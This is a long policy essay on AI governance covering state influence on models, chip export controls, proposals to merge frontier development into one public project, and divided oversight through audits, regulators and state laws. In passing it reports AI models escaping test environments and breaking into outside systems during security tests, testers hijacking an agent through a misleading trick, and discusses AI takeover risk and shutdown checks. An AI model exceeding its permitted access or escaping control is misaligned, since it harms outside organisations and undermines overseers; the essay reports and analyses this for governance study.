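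They also reacted more strongly to requests that could help people organise than to criticism of the government, even when the request involved a peaceful march in support of the government. Research on Chinese social media censorship found a similar pattern, which makes sense if the state fears collective action more than criticism. Changing only the country's name changes the answer, which general caution would not explain.

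The restrictions may remain when someone downloads the model. A filter on a company's website affects only people who use that website, but a refusal trained into the weights is in every downloaded copy. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the two, but they found the China effect in open-weight models too. They also found that the strictest models' restrictions weren't the hardest to get around.

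### State media in American models

A government can influence a model through its training data without any power over the developer. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that state media already does this. They compared a public collection of web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language collection, shared long passages with these articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent.

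Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer that excluded official sites would still collect most of them.

Waight and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on scripted articles from state-controlled news. After 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar topics had a weaker effect. The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human raters, who saw both answers in the same language, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 per cent, as expected by chance.

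Chinese writing may be friendlier to China for reasons other than state control, so the comparison between languages is not decisive. A wider test across 37 countries found that where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language, but this is only a correlation. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the paper, reports in an update that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media at substantially higher rates than the older ones did.

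States can also influence the answers of models that search the web. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found no general preference for state media. But when people asked questions in their country's national language, on any subject, the answers cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as its commercial outlets with similar traffic. This may be partly because state outlets are often free to read, while commercial newspapers charge readers.

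### American chips and foreign developers

The United States has no authority over Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, but it can constrain them by regulating American chip companies such as Nvidia. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and its rules also cover many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. These controls limit how large a model a Chinese developer can train and how many customers it can serve, though the United States can't use them to dictate what the developer builds.

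*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Export controls probably explain some of this gap, although American companies have also spent far more. Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the frontier despite the controls, with Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public models in December.

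The controls have also encouraged China to replace American suppliers. MERICS (2025), a German research institute, says China is arguably the first country to attempt a national AI "stack" of its own chips, software and models. Chinese chip makers' share of the home market had reached 41 per cent by 2026, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The Wire China's *Are government stakes the key to AI sovereignty* argues that the state invested in DeepSeek partly to coordinate its products with the rest of the supply chain. Developers that can't buy American chips have more reason to accept such help, so the controls may increase Beijing's influence over them.

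### Gulf money and American permission

Kalash observes that Gulf states build AI largely with sovereign wealth. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's 2024 funding round, and Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. The same year, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi.

A Gulf government can be a developer's investor, landlord and lawmaker at the same time. This matters little if the developer has many other investors and does 2 per cent of its computing in the Gulf. If the share were 30 per cent, the developer would find it much harder to ignore a threat to cut off electricity or withdraw a permit.

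Washington has similar leverage over the Gulf states, because their data centres need American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The American and Emirati governments can therefore each stop an American developer's project in Abu Dhabi.

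### Public computers in Europe and India

The European Union pays for "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those chips were as powerful as Nvidia's H100, one gigafactory would have about 6 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Newer chips would raise this figure, but several developers might have to share the site.

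Public computing power gives European governments little control over AI developers, because a developer can rent from a cloud company instead. Having this choice should also make European start-ups less dependent on either supplier. But developers that can't afford to rent privately may have to accept the conditions governments attach to public computing power.

India subsidises computing power through the IndiaAI Mission. In 2025 it allocated 4,096 H100 chips to Sarvam AI, a start-up building models for Indian languages. This is substantial help for a small company, but OpenAI was using more than 400 times as much computing power. Kalash describes reports that the government might take a small stake in Sarvam in return for public support. He thinks the size of the stake matters less than the principle that public computing power is an investment for which the public can ask for shares.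 A start-up with no other source of chips would find this hard to refuse.

### New developers, same suppliers

National programmes can add developers without adding much independence. Suppose Europe, India and the United Arab Emirates each fund a developer, and each developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing its chip supply in a given year. The chance of all three losing supply in the same year would be 0.1 per cent if their suppliers were unrelated, but 10 per cent if one American licensing decision would cut off all three.

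Europe has some power of its own because ASML's lithography machines are essential for making the most advanced chips. But the Netherlands, Germany and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, while 29 countries have signed an agreement to set up a Chinese-led AI organisation, as Tanner and colleagues describe. Such groups can make supplies more secure for their members, but they encourage governments to align their national programmes with either the US or China.

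Using Chinese open models also makes Indian companies dependent on China. They can run the models on their own computers, but Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Beijing's draft rules make future releases uncertain. An Indian product that runs a Chinese model on American chips therefore depends on both governments for upgrades.

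These programmes still have value. A country with its own trained researchers and a working model could keep essential services running after a foreign supplier withdrew, even if it couldn't train a better model. It could also test foreign models for political bias in its own languages.

### Developers tied to rival states

American and Chinese developers are independent in that neither government can order both groups to stop. A US president who controlled every American developer would still face capable Chinese models. This also means that neither government alone can impose a common rule on the whole race.

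Models from different countries also have different political gaps. Someone asking about Liu Xiaobo can check a Chinese model's answer against an American one's. However, both models may have learned from the same state media, and some Chinese developers have trained on American models' answers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Foreign developers offer less protection against a government that abuses its power at home. Chinese citizens can't easily use American services, and the Chinese models available to them are especially reluctant to help people organise. In a crisis, AI that refuses to help plan a peaceful march would benefit whoever already held power. People in China or America could use an open model from the other country to resist their own government, but only if they had downloaded it and had enough chips to run it.

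## Should frontier development be merged into a single public project?

A merger would probably reduce racing between western developers. It would also put their most powerful AI under one organisation, and nobody has shown how to restrain such an organisation once it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one western project with several for Forethought and tentatively concluded that a merger would do more harm than good. Someone who thinks AI is very likely to escape human control could reasonably disagree.

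### Four proposals

A single project is one organisation, usually state-led, that does all frontier development for a country or alliance. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have one by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The researchers might not become government employees, because the companies could form a joint venture that worked for the Defense Department much as Boeing does.

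By December 2026 the department was instead buying AI from several competing companies. Leading developers had also committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). But they were still training their models separately.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI its first recommendation. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. Under the two specific measures it listed, the government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and suppliers would have to give the programme's orders priority. Neither measure would require a merger, despite the programme's name.

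Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the leading companies. It would start with one pilot training run and attempt larger ones if that went well. Private projects would remain legal, but the partnership would get priority access to the most advanced chips, and perhaps eventually exclusive access. Allies would probably have no formal vote, so their main power would be the threat to leave.

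In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an international AGI project that would give US allies votes. Its model is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan would not be a founder, and MacAskill hopes its absence would make China more likely to join later.

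Votes would be allocated in proportion to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Other members could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies that bought shares would get no votes.

The United States could therefore settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' consent is the stronger check. If companies bought all of the last 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to meet the voting requirement without any ally. It would still need the consent of five of the eight other founders. But MacAskill's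 draft treaty leaves out the requirement for founders' consent, so as written it might not restrain the United States at all. He expects many of the details to be wrong and published them to invite criticism.

### Racing at home and with China

A merged project would have no domestic rivals, so racing at home should fall. Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller benefit than this suggests, because teams inside the project might still race one another, the merger would end useful competition over safety, and regulation might have slowed the separate developers anyway. How large the benefit is therefore depends on how well a government could regulate several companies. Hadshar and Davidson think it could do so fairly well, but list this among the ways they could be wrong.

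The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could speed up development and give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous stage. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow development. China might also merge its own developers, or try to hold the United States back by blockading Taiwan.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If pooling chips adds four months to its lead, bureaucracy takes away two and China's response takes away three, the lead shrinks to five months. If China has too few chips to respond, the lead grows to eight.

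A longer lead makes AI safer only if the United States uses it to slow down. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China, as the commission did, could find it politically difficult to stop when it mattered most.

### Who would hold the power

A merged project would have more resources than any developer has now, and less reason to share its AI. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to rivals, but the merged project would have no rivals, so the public might get weaker AI, later and at a higher price.

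Careful design could offset some of this concentration of power. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell them, and could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Power might also become concentrated without a merger if one company pulled far ahead, in which case merging would make less difference.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that rules requiring a government's own project to share would be as dependable as competition. The government could later drop the requirement, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling good products to survive.

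### Security against theft

A single project would give thieves fewer security systems to attack, and the government would probably help to defend it. If each of three developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Merging the three would therefore reduce the risk of theft as long as the single project's own chance was lower than that.

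A merger could make theft more likely, because such a tempting target would attract more determined attacks, which might come before its defences were ready. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Whether theft becomes more likely depends on whether the extra protection outweighs the extra effort by thieves. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would have a stronger motive to do so.

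Companies' security needed improvement. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of model weights from level 1 to level 5. Level 3 would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a determined state takes level 4 or 5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level 3. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Hashim and Irwin report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested.

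The highest levels of security would change how researchers live and work. Belfield describes staff in windowless rooms without their own phones, after officials have examined their finances and private lives. A company that imposed these conditions alone would lose researchers to its rivals, and American law would stop it from rejecting non-citizens unless the government required it to. These are good reasons for the government to set and support security standards, but weaker reasons for a merger, because the government could do this for several companies at once.

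### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger

Of the three effects, Hadshar and Davidson worried most about greater concentration of power. They had seen no plan that would reliably stop a powerful project from ignoring its own checks, which could leave a small group in permanent control. They expected a merger to bring only modest benefits, because governments could regulate and protect several developers, and China would probably respond by speeding up its own development.

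They hold this view tentatively, and think a well-designed version of either arrangement would be much better than a badly designed version of the other. Whether either one works may depend on how competent the government is.

Their conclusion also depends on how likely they think AI is to escape control and take over. They put the chance below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Suppose a merger would cut this risk by a quarter but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2 to 6 per cent, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10 per cent, the merger removes 2.5 percentage points of risk and adds 4, so it does harm. If it starts at 40 per cent, the merger removes 10 points and adds 4, so it is clearly worthwhile.

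### What a merger could prevent

The case for merging is strongest if one developer's carelessness could cause an irreversible disaster. With a single project, only one organisation has to get safety right, and it can investigate a warning without falling behind a domestic rival. In Gan's economic model, removing competitors cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent.

Aschenbrenner adds that ordinary regulation would be too slow once AI was rapidly improving itself. Officials might have to decide within days whether ambiguous test results justified delaying a training run for three months, while intelligence reports suggested that China had just stolen the latest model. They could direct a single project with one order instead of having to make several companies obey. He isn't confident that a government would decide well, but he trusts start-ups even less.

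He also thinks that an elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to command such a powerful technology. Courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while AI companies' special governance arrangements are new. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) similarly argues that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

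Public control can still leave the decision to one person. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) points out that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Replacing officers with AI would remove one of the checks that Aschenbrenner relies on.

Some people favour an early merger because they think a merger is inevitable and would go worse in an emergency. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a merger should start early if it is unavoidable, but they doubt that it is. Rising costs may leave fewer developers but still more than one. If training AGI costs $100 billion and customers will pay $250 billion for it, two developers that split the market evenly would each make a profit, but three would each make a loss.

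Buying the companies would also be very expensive. Hashim and colleagues reported that investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Spending the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year would cost about $100 billion today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Buying Anthropic alone would cost about 13 times that. Belfield expects strong legal and political opposition to seizing the companies without payment, which is one reason he prefers a partnership in which they can still make money.

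### Would one project be slower?

Critics object that a merger would delay useful products, including medical ones, because fewer groups would be trying ideas and strict security would slow research and deter recruits. People who fear losing control of AI may see the delay as a benefit. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in 2026 asking the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall.

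But a single project could also be faster. The commission wanted one in order to race, and MacAskill would have it fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He would accept getting AGI sooner if the project had a large enough lead to stop when it needed to. That trade is bad if the project never stops, because the dangerous stage would then come sooner, with no extra time for safety work.

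### Central training, competing services

A government could centralise the largest training runs and leave the rest of the industry to competing companies. In one version that Hadshar and Davidson suggest, the project would be allowed only to pretrain models and test their safety. It would have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell services.

Belfield compares a similar design to a central plant that enriches uranium for many nuclear power stations. The partnership would send the weights to licensed companies or public bodies in each member country. Inspectors would then check that nobody copied the weights or gave the model dangerous abilities through further training.

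If five companies licensed the same model from a central project, they would compete on price and quality, so customers would keep much of the benefit of a market. None of the companies could gain by rushing the next big training run. But all five would inherit the model's flaws, and thieves could try to steal the weights from at least five more places. The central project would also have each new model before anyone else did.

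If pretraining were centrally controlled, companies might start racing again on the work left to them. Central control would not end the race if they could still do as much reinforcement learning as they liked.

It is also hard to decide which training runs are large enough to centralise. MacAskill's draft treaty would require approval for runs above 10^27 operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that, so they would not have needed approval. The project could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more developers and be harder to enforce. Belfield acknowledges that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for proposals like his, which rely on controlling chips.

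Another possibility is to restrict particular abilities instead of large training runs. One paper in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes limiting mainly AI that can do AI research, while encouraging helpful abilities such as forecasting. Companies would have less reason to oppose such a project because they could keep most of their business. The paper leaves open whether such limits are technically possible. A model that writes excellent software already has many of the skills an AI researcher needs.

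Hadshar and Davidson also suggest limiting a leading developer's advantage without a merger, by requiring it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of improvement in methods, a tenfold gap is about 15 months of progress, or less if developers are also adding chips. That is probably longer than the leading companies' current leads over one another, so the rule would matter mainly if one company's lead grew.

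### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project shows how quickly a government can build a new technology once it decides to. Officials did little for two years after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939. The full effort began in December 1941 and produced a working bomb by July 1945. The project also shows that a single organisation can pursue several methods at once, as it did for making bomb material.

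The Manhattan Project did much better at keeping its secrets from the American public than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its work to the Soviets, who tested their own bomb in 1949. Officials had hidden the project from Congress and even from the vice president. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid repeating this and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's leaders.

The Manhattan Project also outlasted its original purpose. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan that August. An AI project that began as a way to beat China might likewise continue even if China fell behind or agreed to stop.

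This history also offers allies little reassurance. Aschenbrenner models his proposed AI alliance on the Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Belfield notes that after the war the United States denied Britain and Canada access to that work.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in one important respect. As Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, the government started that project, ran it and understood the science. Private companies lead AI development, and *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) argues that it is too late for governments to monopolise it. Theft would also be more damaging. The Soviet Union still had to build factories to use what Fuchs passed on, but someone who steals model weights has a finished product and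 needs only enough chips to run it.

### Intelsat

Intelsat is a more hopeful precedent because the United States chose to share control of a technology it could have developed alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded the organisation in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent.

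For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed partners with another 12.5 per cent of the votes, which meant persuading at least one European country. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

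The founders reached agreement within two years by keeping the group small and postponing the hardest questions. They promised to negotiate permanent terms later, and did. Those terms show that a dominant country can give up some control on schedule. From 1973 they capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent and began moving management away from COMSAT, an American company.

The United States needed other countries to agree on satellite radio frequencies and to allow ground stations on their land, so satellites never gave it the power to ignore its partners. AGI would be harder to share because it would have much greater military value. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project with several member countries might be unable to stop the technology from spreading.

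The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. That dependence would help the allies bargain over the project's founding terms, but they would have less influence at a later renegotiation if the project had already stockpiled enough chips.

### Checks that outlast success

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AI improved so quickly that the first project to build AGI could overpower every country outside it. The project could become a world government in practice, and its voting rules would then work only as long as whoever controlled the AI chose to obey them. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in October 2026 about three proposals for developing AI safely, including a similar one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", according to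 The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

A lasting check on the project would have to work without its consent. MacAskill proposes that the leaders of every founding country have access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could unlock the whole model unless two-thirds of those countries agreed.

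Both measures would make a sudden takeover harder, but neither is secure against a host government. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, where officials could try to disconnect the switches. A model also has to be decrypted to run, which might give someone a chance to copy it. MacAskill proposes the encryption only if it is technically feasible.

The AI itself could be another check. The draft treaty would let members forbid training that made the AI loyal to one country or person, so the AI might refuse to help a member that tried to seize control. But the other members would need a way to detect secret retraining, and they might lose it if that member expelled their inspectors.

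Including several governments also has mixed effects. If one of them became authoritarian, the others could oppose it from inside the project. But if an alliance with several armies and most of the chip supply chain abused its power, fewer outsiders would be able to resist. A private company is easier to restrain from outside, because its government can take it over.

Partners have the most bargaining power while the project still needs their chips, money and researchers. At that stage they could insist on holding copies of its models, or on letting independent companies run versions almost as capable as its best. If they accepted only a promise of later access, they would be relying on the kind of promise Britain had in 1943.

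## Can oversight be divided among several independent bodies?

Oversight can be divided among several independent bodies if together they can see what a developer is doing and make it stop. In December 2026, the people who could see the most inside American AI companies were employees, directors and auditors whom those companies paid. The European Commission and the state of California had legal powers but depended heavily on what the companies told them.

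### Four tests of an overseer

Distributed oversight divides the power to inspect, report on or stop a developer among several bodies that do not answer to one another. A useful overseer needs access to the models, records and staff it has to check, and the skill to understand them. It must be independent enough of the developer that it won't lose its income or position over an unwelcome finding. It also needs the power to stop or punish the developer, or to alert someone who can.

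An oversight body that fails one of the four tests can be ineffective even if it passes the other three. For example, an honest and expert evaluator who sees only a company's public model can't warn anyone about a more dangerous model that staff use internally.

| Overseer | Access | Skill | Freedom from the developer | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Wide, but managers choose much of what it sees | Varies by director | Limited | Can stop a project or replace managers |
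| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Often strong in either AI testing or auditing | Limited, if the developer chooses and pays it | Can refuse to approve |
| Government testing institute | Mostly what developers offer | Strong | Strong | Usually advice only |
| Regulator | Can demand documents | Varies | Usually strong | Fines and orders |
| Court | Can order disclosure | Relies on experts | Strong | Binding orders, but only once someone sues |
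| US state | Reports that its laws require | Often limited | Strong | Fines, and rules for companies that operate there |
| Insurer | Whatever the policy requires | Little data on AI disasters | Mixed, because the developer is a customer | Can raise its price or refuse cover |
| Whistleblower | Inside knowledge | Strong | Weak, because the developer is the employer | Can only alert others |

Separate oversight bodies can make up for one another's weaknesses. An engineer who knows about a hidden project can tell a regulator, which can demand the records, and a court can enforce the demand. But an overseer that is independent of the developer may still depend on the government. If a president can dismiss the heads of both the testing institute and the regulator, the two may not act independently of each other.

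### The four layers of the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, relies mainly on people inside the companies or working for them. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
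2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This arrangement covers training as well as release, so it should reach internal models that customers and rivals can't test. It also gives directors more than one source of bad news. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who reported straight to the directors could have told them about such a warning even if executives had dismissed it.

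The directors would still have to act on it. National Law Review notes that the Accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious problem. Founders who control most of the votes could also remove directors who defied them.

The Accord has no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise compliance. It doesn't define "independent auditor", and Business Standard notes that it specifies no common testing method. Companies can choose their own auditors and keep the results secret. If an auditor found that a model could escape its test environment, the public might learn only that the company had completed its audit.

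The Accord also sets no limit on speed. Under a stronger arrangement in the AI Futures Project scenario behind Gan's model, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Both figures are judgements, but they illustrate how much may depend on someone having the power to act on an audit.

President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", Basu reports. Its text leaves open turning the commitments into law. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might also face claims that it had misled customers or investors. This gives the promise more force than its legal status suggests, but such a claim would be hard to bring if outsiders could not see what the auditor had done.

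### Deadlines before standards

According to CNA's account of their 3 December meeting with officials, the signatories also have until 31 December 2026, the deadline for hiring outside auditors, to form the internal team and announce how they will introduce the controls. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, the target date for the board committees' first review.

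An auditor could therefore start work a month before a company must have the standards that the auditor would check. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and standards for the audits themselves still need developing, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. If the companies write those standards without outsiders, they will choose both their auditors and the standards for the audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring also warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns.

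The SI Force, the government body following up on the Accord, has four leaders. According to Crowell & Moring, they are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Department of War. Michael negotiated with Anthropic over military use of Claude and wrote the risk assessment behind the department's ban on the company. He might treat Anthropic fairly, but a court would not normally let someone judge a party he was in dispute with.

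### Choosing and paying the auditor

Without a definition of independence, two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it is assessing, or that agrees to leave major risks out of its report. Competition between auditors can make this worse, because a company could buy a narrow audit from one firm for $200,000 instead of a thorough one from another for $2 million and still meet its commitment. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both pieces come from firms that sell such assessments and would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, but good evidence from another industry shows that the problem is real.

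In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different arrangement over two years. For a random group of factories, they worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. The factories also reduced their pollution.

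AI developers could pay into a similar fund. Rechecking would be harder, because no instrument can measure a model's danger as it can measure smoke, and few evaluators have the necessary skill. If only three firms could do the work, random assignment would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but each firm would soon know the secrets of several competing developers.

California took a smaller step on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate who may audit AI systems for compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors will have to register with the state from 2029 and keep their records for ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or take a job if a financial interest would be likely to impair their judgement.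 Newsom has ordered officials to bring some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, and both let it choose among registered firms. A developer has a reason to volunteer, since an audit may reduce its legal liability for harm. That could encourage careful audits or lead companies to buy the cheapest audit that offers the protection.

### What outside testing has found so far

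Outsiders can find serious faults when a developer gives them access. In 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which used a computer on a customer's behalf. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that the testers found two new flaws and, by combining them with a trick that misled the AI, could take control of the computer in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The test succeeded because OpenAI cooperated and wanted a secure product, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if a fix meant cancelling a model.

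An outside evaluator can also add risk. In three incidents in 2026, Claude got into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured a test environment that was supposed to be a simulation, which gave the model real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. When two companies run a test together, each may assume that the other has checked the connection.

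Audits also go out of date quickly. Developers release models so often that a yearly audit could describe ones customers no longer use. Desai points to a new certification scheme for AI agents that includes technical tests every three months. Even that schedule may be too slow for a model that a company is still training.

### Binding powers in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate models without the developer's consent. It can also restrict the models' sale in the EU and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

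The Commission first used these powers after the summer's escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both developers had already supplied documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The power to do so is a clear advantage over the Accord, which gives nobody outside a company the right to ask for more.

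The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission was planning formal investigations, which could begin in December or slip to January. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a spokesperson saying officials were still assessing the replies. In the nearly five months since OpenAI disclosed its breach, both companies had released new models.

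The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. The Commission's best counterargument is that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applies, Europe will be able to inspect the models developers sell but will have little say over the unreleased models that most worry the developers' own employees.

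The European Commission is independent of both the developers and the American president, but the United States can still put pressure on it. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and could threaten tariffs in response to a fine. The Commission's strongest penalty, keeping a model off the European market, would also deprive European businesses of the model and might not stop the company from using it internally in California.

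### State laws and the fight to override them

American states can fill some of these gaps. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers internal use, which may fall outside the AI Act. It also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has far more experience with wildfires and earthquakes than with AI. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A leading developer could easily afford that, but a public lawsuit could do it much more harm by reducing trust in the company.

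Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. One state's law can protect people in other states, because a company that must audit a model for Illinois would gain little by ignoring the results elsewhere.

Federal law can override state law, but a president can't override it alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which leaves the decision to judges. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes growing tension in September 2026, when company executives endorsed self-regulation in Washington while Governor Newsom was considering new laws.

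In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would override some state laws. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

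Requiring a court's approval is well justified because it would stop a president from blocking a model out of dislike for its developer. The word "imminent" is harder to defend, because if a model could help someone design a virus over the following year, the government might have to wait until the danger was close, and by then someone could have stolen the weights.

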